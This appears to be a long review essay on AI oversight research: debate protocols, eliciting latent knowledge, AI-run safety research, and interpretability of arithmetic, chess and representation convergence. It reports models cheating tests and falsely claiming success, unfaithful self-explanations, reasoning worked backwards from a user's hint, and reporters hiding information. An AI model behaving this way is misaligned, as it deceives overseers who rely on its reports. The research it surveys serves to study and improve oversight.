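*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists four things that a debate-based case for an AI system's safety would need: debate itself, a guarantee that training explores enough strategies, good human input, and a solution to obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) is the most developed attempt at such a solution. One system, the prover, makes the argument. Its opponent, the estimator, no longer has to find the error and only has to say how likely each part is to be true.

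1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward to the extent that the two agree.
2. The prover says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, taking into account how the earlier ones turned out.
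4. These new estimates imply a probability for the original claim. If it differs from the first estimate in the direction the prover named, the prover gains in proportion to the gap. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that subclaim as the new claim.
6. At the bottom, a person judges the last claim, and the prover gains or loses according to how far off the estimator was.

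The stakes rise every round, by a factor of 80 for typical settings of the protocol, so a gain in a late round outweighs everything before it.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives the first subclaim a 99/100 chance of being true, the second a 98/99 chance if the first is true, and so on, until the last has no chance of being true if all the others are. These probabilities multiply to zero, which is consistent with the estimate that the whole claim is false. The prover must then name a subclaim whose estimate is badly wrong. It will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only about one percentage point, and gain almost nothing.

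An honest prover can beat an estimator that misreports probabilities. If the estimator gives a true claim a low probability, it must either give some subclaim a probability that is also too low or contradict its first estimate. The prover follows the error from one subclaim to the next until the estimator contradicts itself or a person judges the final claim.

### Arguments that are too delicate

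The honest prover's strategy fails if the estimator can split a large lie into many small errors. If a true conclusion depends on 100 steps, all of them correct, an estimator that gives each step a 99% chance of being correct arrives at 37% for the conclusion. The prover can't point to any estimate that is off by more than one percentage point.

To prevent this, the honest side's argument must be stable. If every probability moves by less than ε, the probability of the conclusion must move by less than ρε, where ρ is ½ in the main theorem. For example, with three true subclaims and ε = 0.1, the conclusion's probability must move by less than 5 percentage points. If the conclusion needs all three subclaims, lowering each to 90% lowers the conclusion to 73%, which exceeds the limit. If it needs any two of them, it falls only to about 97%, which is within the limit.

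The condition therefore rules out any argument in which every step has to hold, including proofs and most long deductions. It favours conclusions with several separate lines of support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare it to the sensitivity analysis in a review of medical or scientific studies, where researchers drop one study at a time and check whether the conclusion still holds.

The tumour example passes this test when the majority is clear. If the estimator is off by 0.1 on every cue, about 5,400 of the 6,000 cues for malignant still count. If the split is 5,100 to 4,900, only 4,590 still count, which is less than half of the total, and the verdict flips. But the protocol can't handle 10,000 subclaims at once, because the proof's limit on the estimator's work grows with 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is about a million for 10 subclaims and about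 10³⁰ for 50. Sorting the cues into groups of ten and taking a vote in each group makes the verdict unstable again, since the result in a group that splits six to four depends on a single cue.

An unstable argument makes the protocol less useful but not unsafe. An honest estimator still does well on average against false claims, but honest provers can't get some true claims accepted. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to make an argument stable by replacing each human judgement with a vote over many independent pieces of evidence. However, the protocol doesn't check that the pieces are independent, so if they share a flaw, the vote can be wrong and the judge would have no warning.

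Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples. The difficulty in those was always to accept long honest arguments while rejecting obfuscated ones, and a rule that rejects both doesn't solve it. In the same discussion, Irving agreed with much of this and added that the estimator must know what the prover knows, for instance because both are copies of one model. Otherwise, a much stronger prover could hide errors that the estimator has no way to suspect. Another commenter asked what happens if people are biased, say by always rating unpleasant claims as improbable. Irving answered that systematic bias can break the scheme before the protocol even starts.

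### Whether training finds the honest strategy

If the theorem's conditions hold and training reaches the right equilibrium, the prover's answers are correct with probability above 1 − 4ε. Guaranteeing 96% requires an ε of 0.01, which under the theorem's settings means at least hundreds of subclaims per level. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the estimator needs as much computation as their proof allows. The proof also constructs the estimator using the true answers, which nobody has in practice. It shows that a good estimator exists, but training would have to find it.

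Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train a prover and an estimator to debate. They started both roles from the same one-billion-parameter language model, and later tried models with three and eight billion. The questions were about long reading passages. A stronger model stood in for the human judge at the bottom of the debate. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear trend. The prover's reward stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. In one debate they print, the subclaims have little to do with the claim they are meant to support, and the estimates are all close to 50%.

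Guan and Hou conclude that a game can reward honesty at its equilibrium without training ever reaching it, and they call the failure structural. The experiment only weakly supports this, since the incentives can't work if the prover can't split a claim coherently. They list model size as a limitation and say their results don't refute the protocol. They didn't test obfuscated arguments, because the models failed to learn even without them.

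### Translating what a model knows

Some knowledge may have no compact, stable argument behind it. Barnes mentions Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate a language without ever seeing a translation. Such a model might infer what a sentence means from how its words occur in millions of others, and there might be no short argument for its translation. A supervisor would then want to get at the knowledge without an argument.

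Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe this problem in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault by predicting what the cameras will show after each possible course of action. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and tampers with a camera so the picture still looks normal. The system may represent the theft internally, since that helps it predict the footage, but a person watching the footage would see nothing wrong. The developers therefore train a second program, the reporter, to read the system's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

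The developers can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer. Two very different reporters do equally well on those cases. One translates the system's internal state into human terms. The other works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. The two disagree only when the footage fools people, and in those cases the developers have no correct answers to train on.

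The report goes through a series of proposals and looks for a way in which each could fail:

- Developers could give the people who label the training cases better tools, so that less fools them. But the system may still know more than they do, and the reporter can learn to imitate the better-equipped people.
- They could prefer the simplest reporter. But if the system's concepts are very unlike human ones, translating them may take a more complicated program than imitating a person does.
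- They could prefer the fastest reporter. The same objection applies, because translation may also take more computation.
- They could reward answers that help another AI system to work out what happened in the vault. But a reporter could say what people expect to hear and hide the useful information in its choice of words.

These counterexamples could arise in training, though the report doesn't claim that they are likely. They show that none of the proposals is guaranteed to work. If a model's concepts are close to ours, the honest translation may well be the simplest one, so how serious the problem is depends on what concepts trained networks learn.

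### Safety research that people cannot check

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute considered what would happen if AI agents did a growing share of the research into whether the next generation of agents is safe. That research would produce an overall safety assessment, a probability that the next agent is not scheming. They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if every agent involved is trying to help.

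Some of the errors that agents would make and humans wouldn't are subtler than a file name that reveals a test. Models can recognise an author from small clues in a text, so a test could reveal its purpose to the tested model through features that no reviewer would think to examine. Agents would also produce far more research than people do, which would leave reviewers less time for each paper.

Their other main concern is correlated evidence, as with the ten studies that all rely on one theory. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds that a model is safe start at even and each study doubles them. If the studies were independent, the odds would become 1,024 to 1, and the risk that the model is unsafe would be about 0.1%. But if the shared theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case none of the studies provides any evidence, the risk is about 5%. Agents that share weights and training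 data are likely to share assumptions too.

Comparing the studies in pairs would not always reveal such a link. For example, one paper might report the result of a coin toss, another the result of a second toss, and a third whether the two match. Any two of these findings are unrelated to each other, but together they determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues say that current methods of scalable oversight have no satisfactory way to combine evidence like this.

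In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether. They abandoned the idea after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. But an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

The paper is an argument that cites measurements from elsewhere and contains no experiments of its own. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models sometimes hand in misleading work when they can't do a task. They are weak evidence about errors that reviewers miss, because the testers knew in advance that no honest solution existed. Bowkis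 and colleagues also accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

The point about correlated evidence follows from simple probability and doesn't need an experiment, but the paper doesn't measure how strongly AI-written studies share their errors or compare how often reviewers miss human and AI mistakes. It proposes an experiment that would help with this, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and a second team, with AI assistance, tries to find them.

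## How trained networks solve problems when examined from the inside

Oversight would be easier if AI systems reached their answers in ways that people could follow. To find out whether they do, researchers have studied the internal computations of trained networks, mostly on tasks with known answers, such as sums and chess puzzles. Knowing the answer lets them concentrate on how the network reaches it.

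### Finding the parts that matter

A transformer has two main kinds of parts, attention heads and neurons. Attention heads move information from one token to another. Every layer has a block of neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the information at a single token and outputs one number, called its activation. Researchers find out which parts matter for a task by replacing a value inside the network and checking whether the answer changes.

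Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, did this with short problems such as "226 − 68 =":

1. They ran the model on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved the output of every part.
2. They ran it on "226 − 68 =" but replaced the output of one part with the saved value.
3. They measured how far the probability of 158 fell and the probability of 38 rose.

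The researchers measured the effect of every part of the model across many pairs of problems. The parts with the largest effects make up a circuit, the small set of parts responsible for most of the model's performance on one task. To test the circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average values. By their measure, the model kept 96% of its performance.

Such an experiment shows that a part influences the answer, but not what the part computes. It can miss a part if another one takes over its function. A circuit may also leave out whatever causes the model's mistakes.

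In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) looked for this last problem in a well-studied circuit from GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model has to complete sentences like "Sara and Courtney went to the park, and Courtney gave a bone to" with the name that has appeared only once. It picks the wrong name about 0.9% of the time. Four versions of the circuit reproduced 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's right choices but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The version researchers worked out by hand reproduced 15% of the errors. Because errors are rare, that version still agrees with the model on nearly 99% of all sentences, so it would seem almost complete if tested on ordinary examples.

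Restoring 63 small pieces that the hand-made circuit had left out raised the share of the network's errors it reproduced from 14% to 75%, and lowered the share of right choices it reproduced by less than half a percentage point. Some of these pieces carried information about the object being given. In 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, the circuit switched to the right name when it received information about a snack instead of the original object. The object doesn't affect who receives it, so a person looking for a sensible method would have little reason to include that information. The gap between right choices and errors was smaller on some other tasks, and in one case it disappeared. But a supervisor mainly wants to predict errors, and a circuit that contains only the sensible part of the computation can miss them.

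### Many small rules for one subtraction

Nikankin and colleagues then asked what the parts of the arithmetic circuit compute. They studied four language models, focusing on Llama3-8B, which treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position in the text. From about the middle of the network, a simple classifier can read the answer from the internal state at that position. About 200 neurons in each of these 16 later layers, or 1.5% of the layer's total, are enough to get the answer right.

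Researchers plotted the activations of 3,200 neurons for each of the four basic arithmetic operations, using every pair of numbers. Many of the plots showed a pattern that a person can recognise. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a certain last digit, to an even first number or to two equal numbers.

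None of these rules picks out 158 by itself. In an invented and much smaller version, three rules apply to 226 − 68, and each adds one point to every answer that fits it:

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Between 120 and 160 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **158** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Only 158 fits all three rules. Without the rule about the last digit, every number from 150 to 160 would tie.

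The real model has many overlapping rules, so it can often do without one of them. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one kind of rule, accuracy on the problems that rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Switching off neurons for several rules that applied to the same problem did much more damage than switching off the same number of other neurons. In another of the models, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. These experiments are good evidence that the rules produce the answer.

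A program matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one kind of rule. Nikankin and colleagues could not clearly identify a pattern in the rest. They conclude that the models use a bag of heuristics rather than following a general algorithm or memorising every sum.

The model's mistakes are hard to explain by individual rules, whereas a pupil who subtracts column by column and gets a wrong answer has made a mistake in a particular column. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model solved with 50 that it failed. On average, more rules applied to the failed problems, but together they supported the right answer slightly less. So a supervisor with a list of the rules that applied to each problem could not have told which answers were wrong.

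*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) later found that, in three Llama 3 models, many of the most important neurons were the same whether a calculation was written in symbols, as a word problem or as Python code. The format still made a big difference to accuracy, with Llama-3-8B getting 97% of multiplications right in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in word problems. When the model failed an addition or subtraction in symbols, copying the activations of the shared neurons from a successful run in another format corrected the answer more than 97% of the time.

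Naganna and colleagues infer that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of a different one. The repair is weaker evidence for this than it appears from the 97% figure. The shared neurons are in the layers where the answer forms, so copying their activations from a successful run may just copy the answer. If so, the repair doesn't explain why those neurons had the wrong values.

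### Numbers as positions on dials

Other researchers describe the same skill in terms of trigonometry. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues examined a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network represented each number as an angle and added numbers by combining their angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a similar method in three general language models that nobody had trained specifically to add.

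They describe the internal state for a number a as a line and four dials. The position on the line grows in proportion to a. The dials complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A dial that turns once every T numbers needs two values, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), so the line and the dials take nine values in all. To add two numbers, the network turns each dial by the first number and then by the second. For 36 + 59, the dials read as follows:

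| Numbers per turn | 36 | 59 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The slowest dial already shows 95, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the dial with ten numbers, neighbours are 36 degrees apart, so the last digit is much less likely to be misread. The line separates 95 from 195, which look the same on all four dials.

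To test this description, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the network's internal state for one of the numbers with the nine-value version. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the full original state. In GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, attention heads bring the two numbers together, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the dials for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 convert them into an answer. They could not isolate how the network combines the angles, but they suspect it uses identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

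The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the dials describe how the network stores numbers and the rules describe what single neurons do with them. A neuron that is active when the answer ends in 8 could be responding to the dial with ten numbers, and one that is active between 150 and 180 could be responding to the line and the slowest dial. In GPT-J, the activity of the important neurons rises and falls with the periods of the dials. When the researchers replaced these neurons' inputs with values calculated from the line and the dials, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values.

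Researchers still disagree about whether these findings describe a single procedure. Nikankin and colleagues regard such periodic features as one part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the method they found could be one of several that a model uses together, and it had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. The line and dials also did worse than a general-purpose summary of the same size on whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and simple equations. Addition has a fairly compact description, at least in some models, but nobody has shown that the rest of arithmetic does.

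### The model's account of its own addition

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers built a more readable approximation of the model, followed the computation through it, and then checked their conclusions by suppressing or swapping the corresponding activity in the real model. They say this method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

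The model adds 36 and 59 along two paths. One estimates the size of the result by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives about 92. The other works with the last digits, and finds that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. The second path resembles what people do, because the model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, but the first isn't part of the method taught in school.

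When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths. Their explanation is that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add as training adjusted the network until its predictions were right.

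The reply is a sound argument for 95 but poor evidence of how the model will do on other sums. Suppose a model relied only on these two paths. A person who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59, and the model would also get 85 if its estimate came out at 89. A person can't make that mistake on 36 + 51, which needs no carrying, but the model would answer 77 if its estimate came out at 81. A supervisor who believed the explanation would have no reason to test sums with no carrying.

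The explanation also doesn't show where else the model uses this mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues found that the part that adds a 6 and a 9 is also active when the model predicts years in academic references. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, and volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced this part with the one that adds two 9s, the model predicted 1998.

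Reasoning that a model writes *before* it answers can be closer to the real computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, researchers traced its computation and found that it used the square root of 64, as it had written. But when it couldn't work out the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. In another version of this problem, the model had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user suggested that the result was 4. The model worked backwards from the 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested result, the reasoning changed to match it. They chose these examples with a clear guess about what they would find, so they don't know how well the method would expose false reasoning that nobody suspected.

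Models may still have some access to their own workings. In some experiments, researchers insert the activity pattern for a concept into a model, then ask it whether it notices an inserted thought and what the thought is. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the simplest explanation for successes may be a set of narrow circuits, one of which might detect unusual activity. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that two large open models could tell that something unusual had happened but couldn't reliably name the concept. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that an anomaly detector would give the same results in this experiment as real introspection. Either way, detecting an anomaly falls far short of describing how the model does addition.

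Training might make models better at explaining themselves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to give explanations that match the results of interpretability experiments. It found evidence that the models used access to their own mechanisms that an outside observer would lack. But the training needs those experimental results, so for mechanisms that researchers can't yet measure, a supervisor would have to hope that the model's explanations are still accurate, as with the reporter in the guarded diamond example.

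### Look-ahead and caution in one chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that normally uses a neural network to guide a search through possible continuations. The network also plays well without search, choosing a move in a single forward pass. It has 15 layers and two outputs, one that ranks the possible moves and one that predicts who will win.

Jenner and colleagues found in 2024 that a chess-playing network looks ahead. They used puzzles in which the player makes a move, the opponent replies and the player moves again. When they replaced the network's internal values at the square where the player's second move would land, the network became much less likely to find the first move. One attention head carried information from that square back to the square of the first move. A simple classifier could also often identify the player's second move from the network's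 internal state. Human chess players work out moves in a similar way, but nobody had programmed the network to do this.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to longer puzzles. The network uses information up to seven moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, although the signal for the seventh is weak. It also processes alternative lines of play. Its behaviour depends heavily on the type of position, so it doesn't seem to use one routine for everything. For example, the attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters much more when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved than in other positions.

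The network can also find the right move and then play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the internal state after each layer through the network's output stage to see which move it would have chosen at that point. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move was the top choice at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Almost half of these puzzles lead to checkmate. The researchers repeated the 2024 tests on the collected puzzles and found that the look-ahead was working much as usual.

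In 87% of these puzzles, the solution involves giving up material, but the network usually chose a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues found that its last layers put increasing weight on its own king's safety and on limiting the opponent's threats. To test whether this weighting caused the errors, they shifted the internal state at a late layer so that the opponent's threats counted for less. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

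This is good evidence that caution plays a part, but the percentage probably overstates how often caution overrides a solution. The winning move in a puzzle is often a sacrifice, so almost any push towards attacking play should help. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. With the change, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no solution to override. It failed 129 puzzles that it had previously solved.

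The network's other output, which estimates its chances of winning, often contradicted its choice of move. In 97.0% of the 8,648 puzzles, the network rated its chances higher after the right move than after the move it chose. A supervisor who doesn't play chess could use such contradictions as a warning sign. They would be less useful if the two outputs also often disagreed when the chosen move was right.

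The training method doesn't seem to be at fault. Leela is trained to predict which moves a search will favour, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles, it gave the right move 93.1% of the weight on average. Such positions are rare in ordinary games, and the network was probably doing what works well in other positions.

The same network therefore combines an algorithm with rules of thumb. Someone who had found only the look-ahead algorithm would expect the network to find a checkmate in two moves, but it would miss the checkmate in many of these puzzles.

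### Why training finds parallel shortcuts

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it favours methods that do many steps at once. This is one reason trained networks solve problems differently from humans.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied tasks in which a system has a limited number of states and each input changes its state by a fixed rule. Suppose a counter stands on one of three squares in a row, A, B and C. It receives the moves right, right, left, right, and ignores any move that would take it off the end. A person would move the counter one square at a time. A network can instead combine the moves in pairs, as in the odd-or-even example:

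- Right, right leads to C from any square.
- Left, right leads to B from A or B, and to C from C.
- Together, the four moves lead to C from any square.

Someone looking inside such a network for the counter's position after the second move might not find it. The network would instead hold small tables showing where each stretch of moves leads from every possible starting position.

Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can always handle T steps of such a task with a number of layers that grows only with log T. For many tasks, a fixed number of layers is enough for any T. For a counter on a row of squares, that number is two, however long the row and the list of moves. These proofs show only that shortcuts exist, but in experiments with a wide range of tasks, transformers learned them through ordinary training.

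The shortcuts were less reliable on inputs unlike those in training, such as longer sequences. The odd-or-even task suggests one reason. A single layer can count all the 1s in a sequence at once, and its neurons can then convert the count to odd or even. If the count never exceeded 40 in training, those neurons have not learned that 41 is odd. A running tally has no such limit, because every step is the same. When Liu and colleagues trained models to write down the intermediate states and to rely mostly on recent ones, the models learned the step-by-step method instead.

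The theory covers exact solutions to small artificial tasks. It explains why step-by-step methods don't naturally suit a forward pass, but not why language models subtract with thousands of imperfect rules. One possible reason is that a rule that is right more often than not improves predictions as soon as the network learns it, while half of an algorithm may not help at all. Nikankin and colleagues found that the rules in one model built up gradually over training, which fits this idea but doesn't prove it.

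### When every rule is clear but the sum is not

The arithmetic results can also be interpreted more hopefully. If people can recognise the pattern behind nine out of ten important neurons, the method is hardly alien, and a patient supervisor could understand it by reading the rules.

The labels are rougher than this suggests. A neuron gets a rule's label if the problems that activate it overlap enough with those the rule covers, and the threshold is only 0.6. Nikankin and colleagues chose the rule types themselves and acknowledge that this may impose human ideas on the model. In the study by Naganna and colleagues, on average only 31% of the shared neurons got exactly the same labels for symbols, word problems and code.

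Even with perfect labels, a supervisor would need a reason to think that the rules together give the right answer in cases nobody has tested. A short proof shows that column subtraction works for all numbers, but the best available way to check the rules is to try them. Trying every case is easy for numbers below 1,000, because there are only a million pairs and a computer can calculate the answers, but nobody can list every possible chest scan with the right diagnosis.

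Sometimes the whole does have a short description, such as the line and dials, which summarise the work of thousands of neurons and take a person only a few minutes to learn. But finding that description took a research project on one of the simplest skills a model has, and the description is still incomplete. The language models in these arithmetic studies date from 2024 or earlier and had to answer in a single step. More capable models may have learned neater algorithms that are easier to describe, or just many more rules.

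## Concepts that models have and people lack

Nikankin and colleagues could recognise a pattern in nine out of ten arithmetic neurons because the patterns used ideas that people already have, such as "ends in 8". A model might also use distinctions that match no human idea. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call these xeno-representations in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026). People would be unable to express a xeno-representation in their own concepts even after finding it, whereas they often understand an idea they were merely unlikely to think of as soon as they hear it.

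### Finding a concept without understanding it

Pierucci and colleagues separate two tasks that interpretability researchers usually do together. To identify a representation, researchers locate it in the network, measure when it is active and test what happens when they strengthen or suppress it. To interpret it, they say in human terms what it distinguishes. Researchers have done both for refusal in some language models, where one direction in the internal state is associated with refusing a request. Removing that direction made refusals much rarer, and adding it made them more common. Researchers could run the same kinds of experiments on a xeno-representation, but they couldn't say in human terms what it distinguishes.

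In one invented example, the same component of a model activates when someone makes a false promise in a dialogue, when a piece of music leads up to a final chord and then avoids it, when an exception changes how a legal rule should be read, and when a branch near the end of a program changes its output. "Overturned expectation" roughly covers these cases, but the model might be using a more precise relation that people have no word for.

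A supervisor could still monitor such a component or switch it off, and Pierucci and colleagues argue that control may sometimes have to come before understanding. But monitoring is only useful if the supervisor knows whether the component's activity is a bad sign. Without an interpretation, the supervisor would have to learn that from past outcomes, as with component 4,117 in the tumour example.

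Pierucci and colleagues don't report finding a xeno-representation. They would look for a structure that researchers can locate reliably, that changes the model's behaviour when altered, and for which every attempt at a stable description fails. The last condition is hard to establish, because there may be a description nobody has thought of yet. A researcher who knew no trigonometry might have classed the dials that language models use for addition as xeno-representations.

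### More properties than descriptions

The formal argument for xeno-representations starts with a count of the possible properties of a network's internal state. A property here is a way of sorting all the possible states into two groups. Ten neurons that can each be on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible properties, a number with 309 digits.

A network with infinitely many possible states would have some properties that no finite description could capture. Finite descriptions are strings of symbols, which can be listed in order of length, and Cantor's theorem shows that no such list can cover all the properties. Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many states, and anyone could in principle describe a property by listing the states that have it. But these lists quickly get too long to use. With only 40 on-off neurons,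 most properties need a description of about a trillion bits.

The mathematics is correct but shows very little about trained networks. Almost all real numbers also lack a finite description, yet every number anyone has calculated has one, namely the calculation. Similarly, a network's parameters describe every property it computes. "The states in which component 4,117 is above 0.5" specifies a property exactly, and for a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters, the full description takes up about 16 gigabytes. Any xeno-representation that researchers located would therefore have a finite description, but not a short one in human concepts. The count doesn't show how many of a network's representations are like that. Pierucci and colleagues agree that only experiments can show whether trained models use such distinctions.

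Pierucci and colleagues argue that language models should pick up many human categories because they learn mostly from human text, but that training favours whatever improves prediction, whether or not people have a concept for it. The pressure towards human concepts may be weaker still when AI agents learn to cooperate with each other. In an experiment they cite, agents that started with human language drifted away from it when training rewarded only success at a joint task.

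### Why researchers keep finding familiar concepts

Interpretability research keeps finding human concepts such as refusal, sentiment and geographical location, which is odd if alien concepts are common. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to Fermi's question about why nobody has seen any aliens. They suspect a selection effect. Researchers usually choose a human concept, collect examples of it and then search the network for a match. Even when they start without a concept, they tend to count the search as a success if people can label what it finds.

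AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, is a useful test because it learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be decoded from its network fairly accurately. AlphaZero can't have learned these concepts by imitating people, so they probably help any good player. But the study mostly searched for concepts that people already had, so it can't show how much of the network those concepts account for.

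In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength. They describe this as a drift towards alien representations. The deeper layers could also be dropping information they no longer need once they are choosing a move, or storing it in a form that the test misses.

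### Whether capable models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argued that as models become more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even if one model learns from images and another from text, because all of them are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. If all learners converge on the same concepts because they are modeling the same reality, people presumably do too, and models should have few concepts that people lack.

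To measure this, researchers give a vision model a set of pictures and a language model the captions. For each picture, they list the k other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly to it. They do the same for its caption with the language model, then count how many picture-caption pairs appear on both lists. With 1,001 pairs and k = 10, the lists from two unrelated models would overlap by about 1% on average. Other measures, called global, compare the whole pattern of similarities at once.

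Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why larger models can look more alike by accident. First, larger models use more values to represent each item, and on global measures accidental similarity grows roughly with d/n, where d is the number of values per item and n is the number of items. Second, larger models have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models give 2,304, and the best accidental match tends to be higher when there are more comparisons.

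To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, then repeated the comparison, including the choice of the best layers. They did this many times and counted only the part of the real score above the range typical of shuffled pairs. The convergence on global measures then largely disappeared. Models still matched on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were.

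That correction may go too far. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that taking the best match over all layers before correcting for chance can remove the global trend. On the LLaMA-1 models, this procedure turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end, the trend in language-model size kept its direction. They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

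Koepke and colleagues found that agreement on neighbours collapses when the set of pictures gets larger. Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to a change of scale. The ten nearest of 1,000 pictures are the nearest 1%, but the ten nearest of 100,000 are the nearest 0.01%, which is a much finer comparison. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the size of the set, agreement stayed nearly stable in several tests.

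Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could converge on the same distinction while people still had no description for it. If both models place two scans close together, a doctor can't tell from that alone what the scans have in common. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns more generally against inferring what a representation is about from similar structure alone. The tests also rely on captions, which cover only what people can put into words.

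If models converged on the same concepts, an explanation that researchers worked out for one model would be more likely to apply to others. But a second model would be less useful to a supervisor as an independent check, since it might agree with the first for the same unreadable reason.

### Image patterns that people cannot see

There is older evidence that networks can use real information that people miss. Researchers had long known that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mistake a picture of a dog for a cat. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such changes only exploit faults in the network. They altered pictures until a network put them in the wrong class, then relabelled each picture with that class. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled "cat", for example.

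The researchers trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with the right labels. In the strictest version, it got about 44% right, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. The faint patterns must have carried information about what cats and dogs look like.

Other researchers disputed how general this finding is. Nakkiran soon constructed alterations that fooled a network but from which a new one learned almost nothing, so at least some alterations work only because of faults in the network. In 2023, Li and colleagues found that the faint patterns were largely useless to networks trained by other methods, which suggests that the patterns are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

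These patterns are also a weak example of an alien concept, because people know what a cat is and just can't see this evidence for one. But they show that a network can be right for reasons that nobody could check by looking at the picture.

### Searching AlphaZero for new concepts

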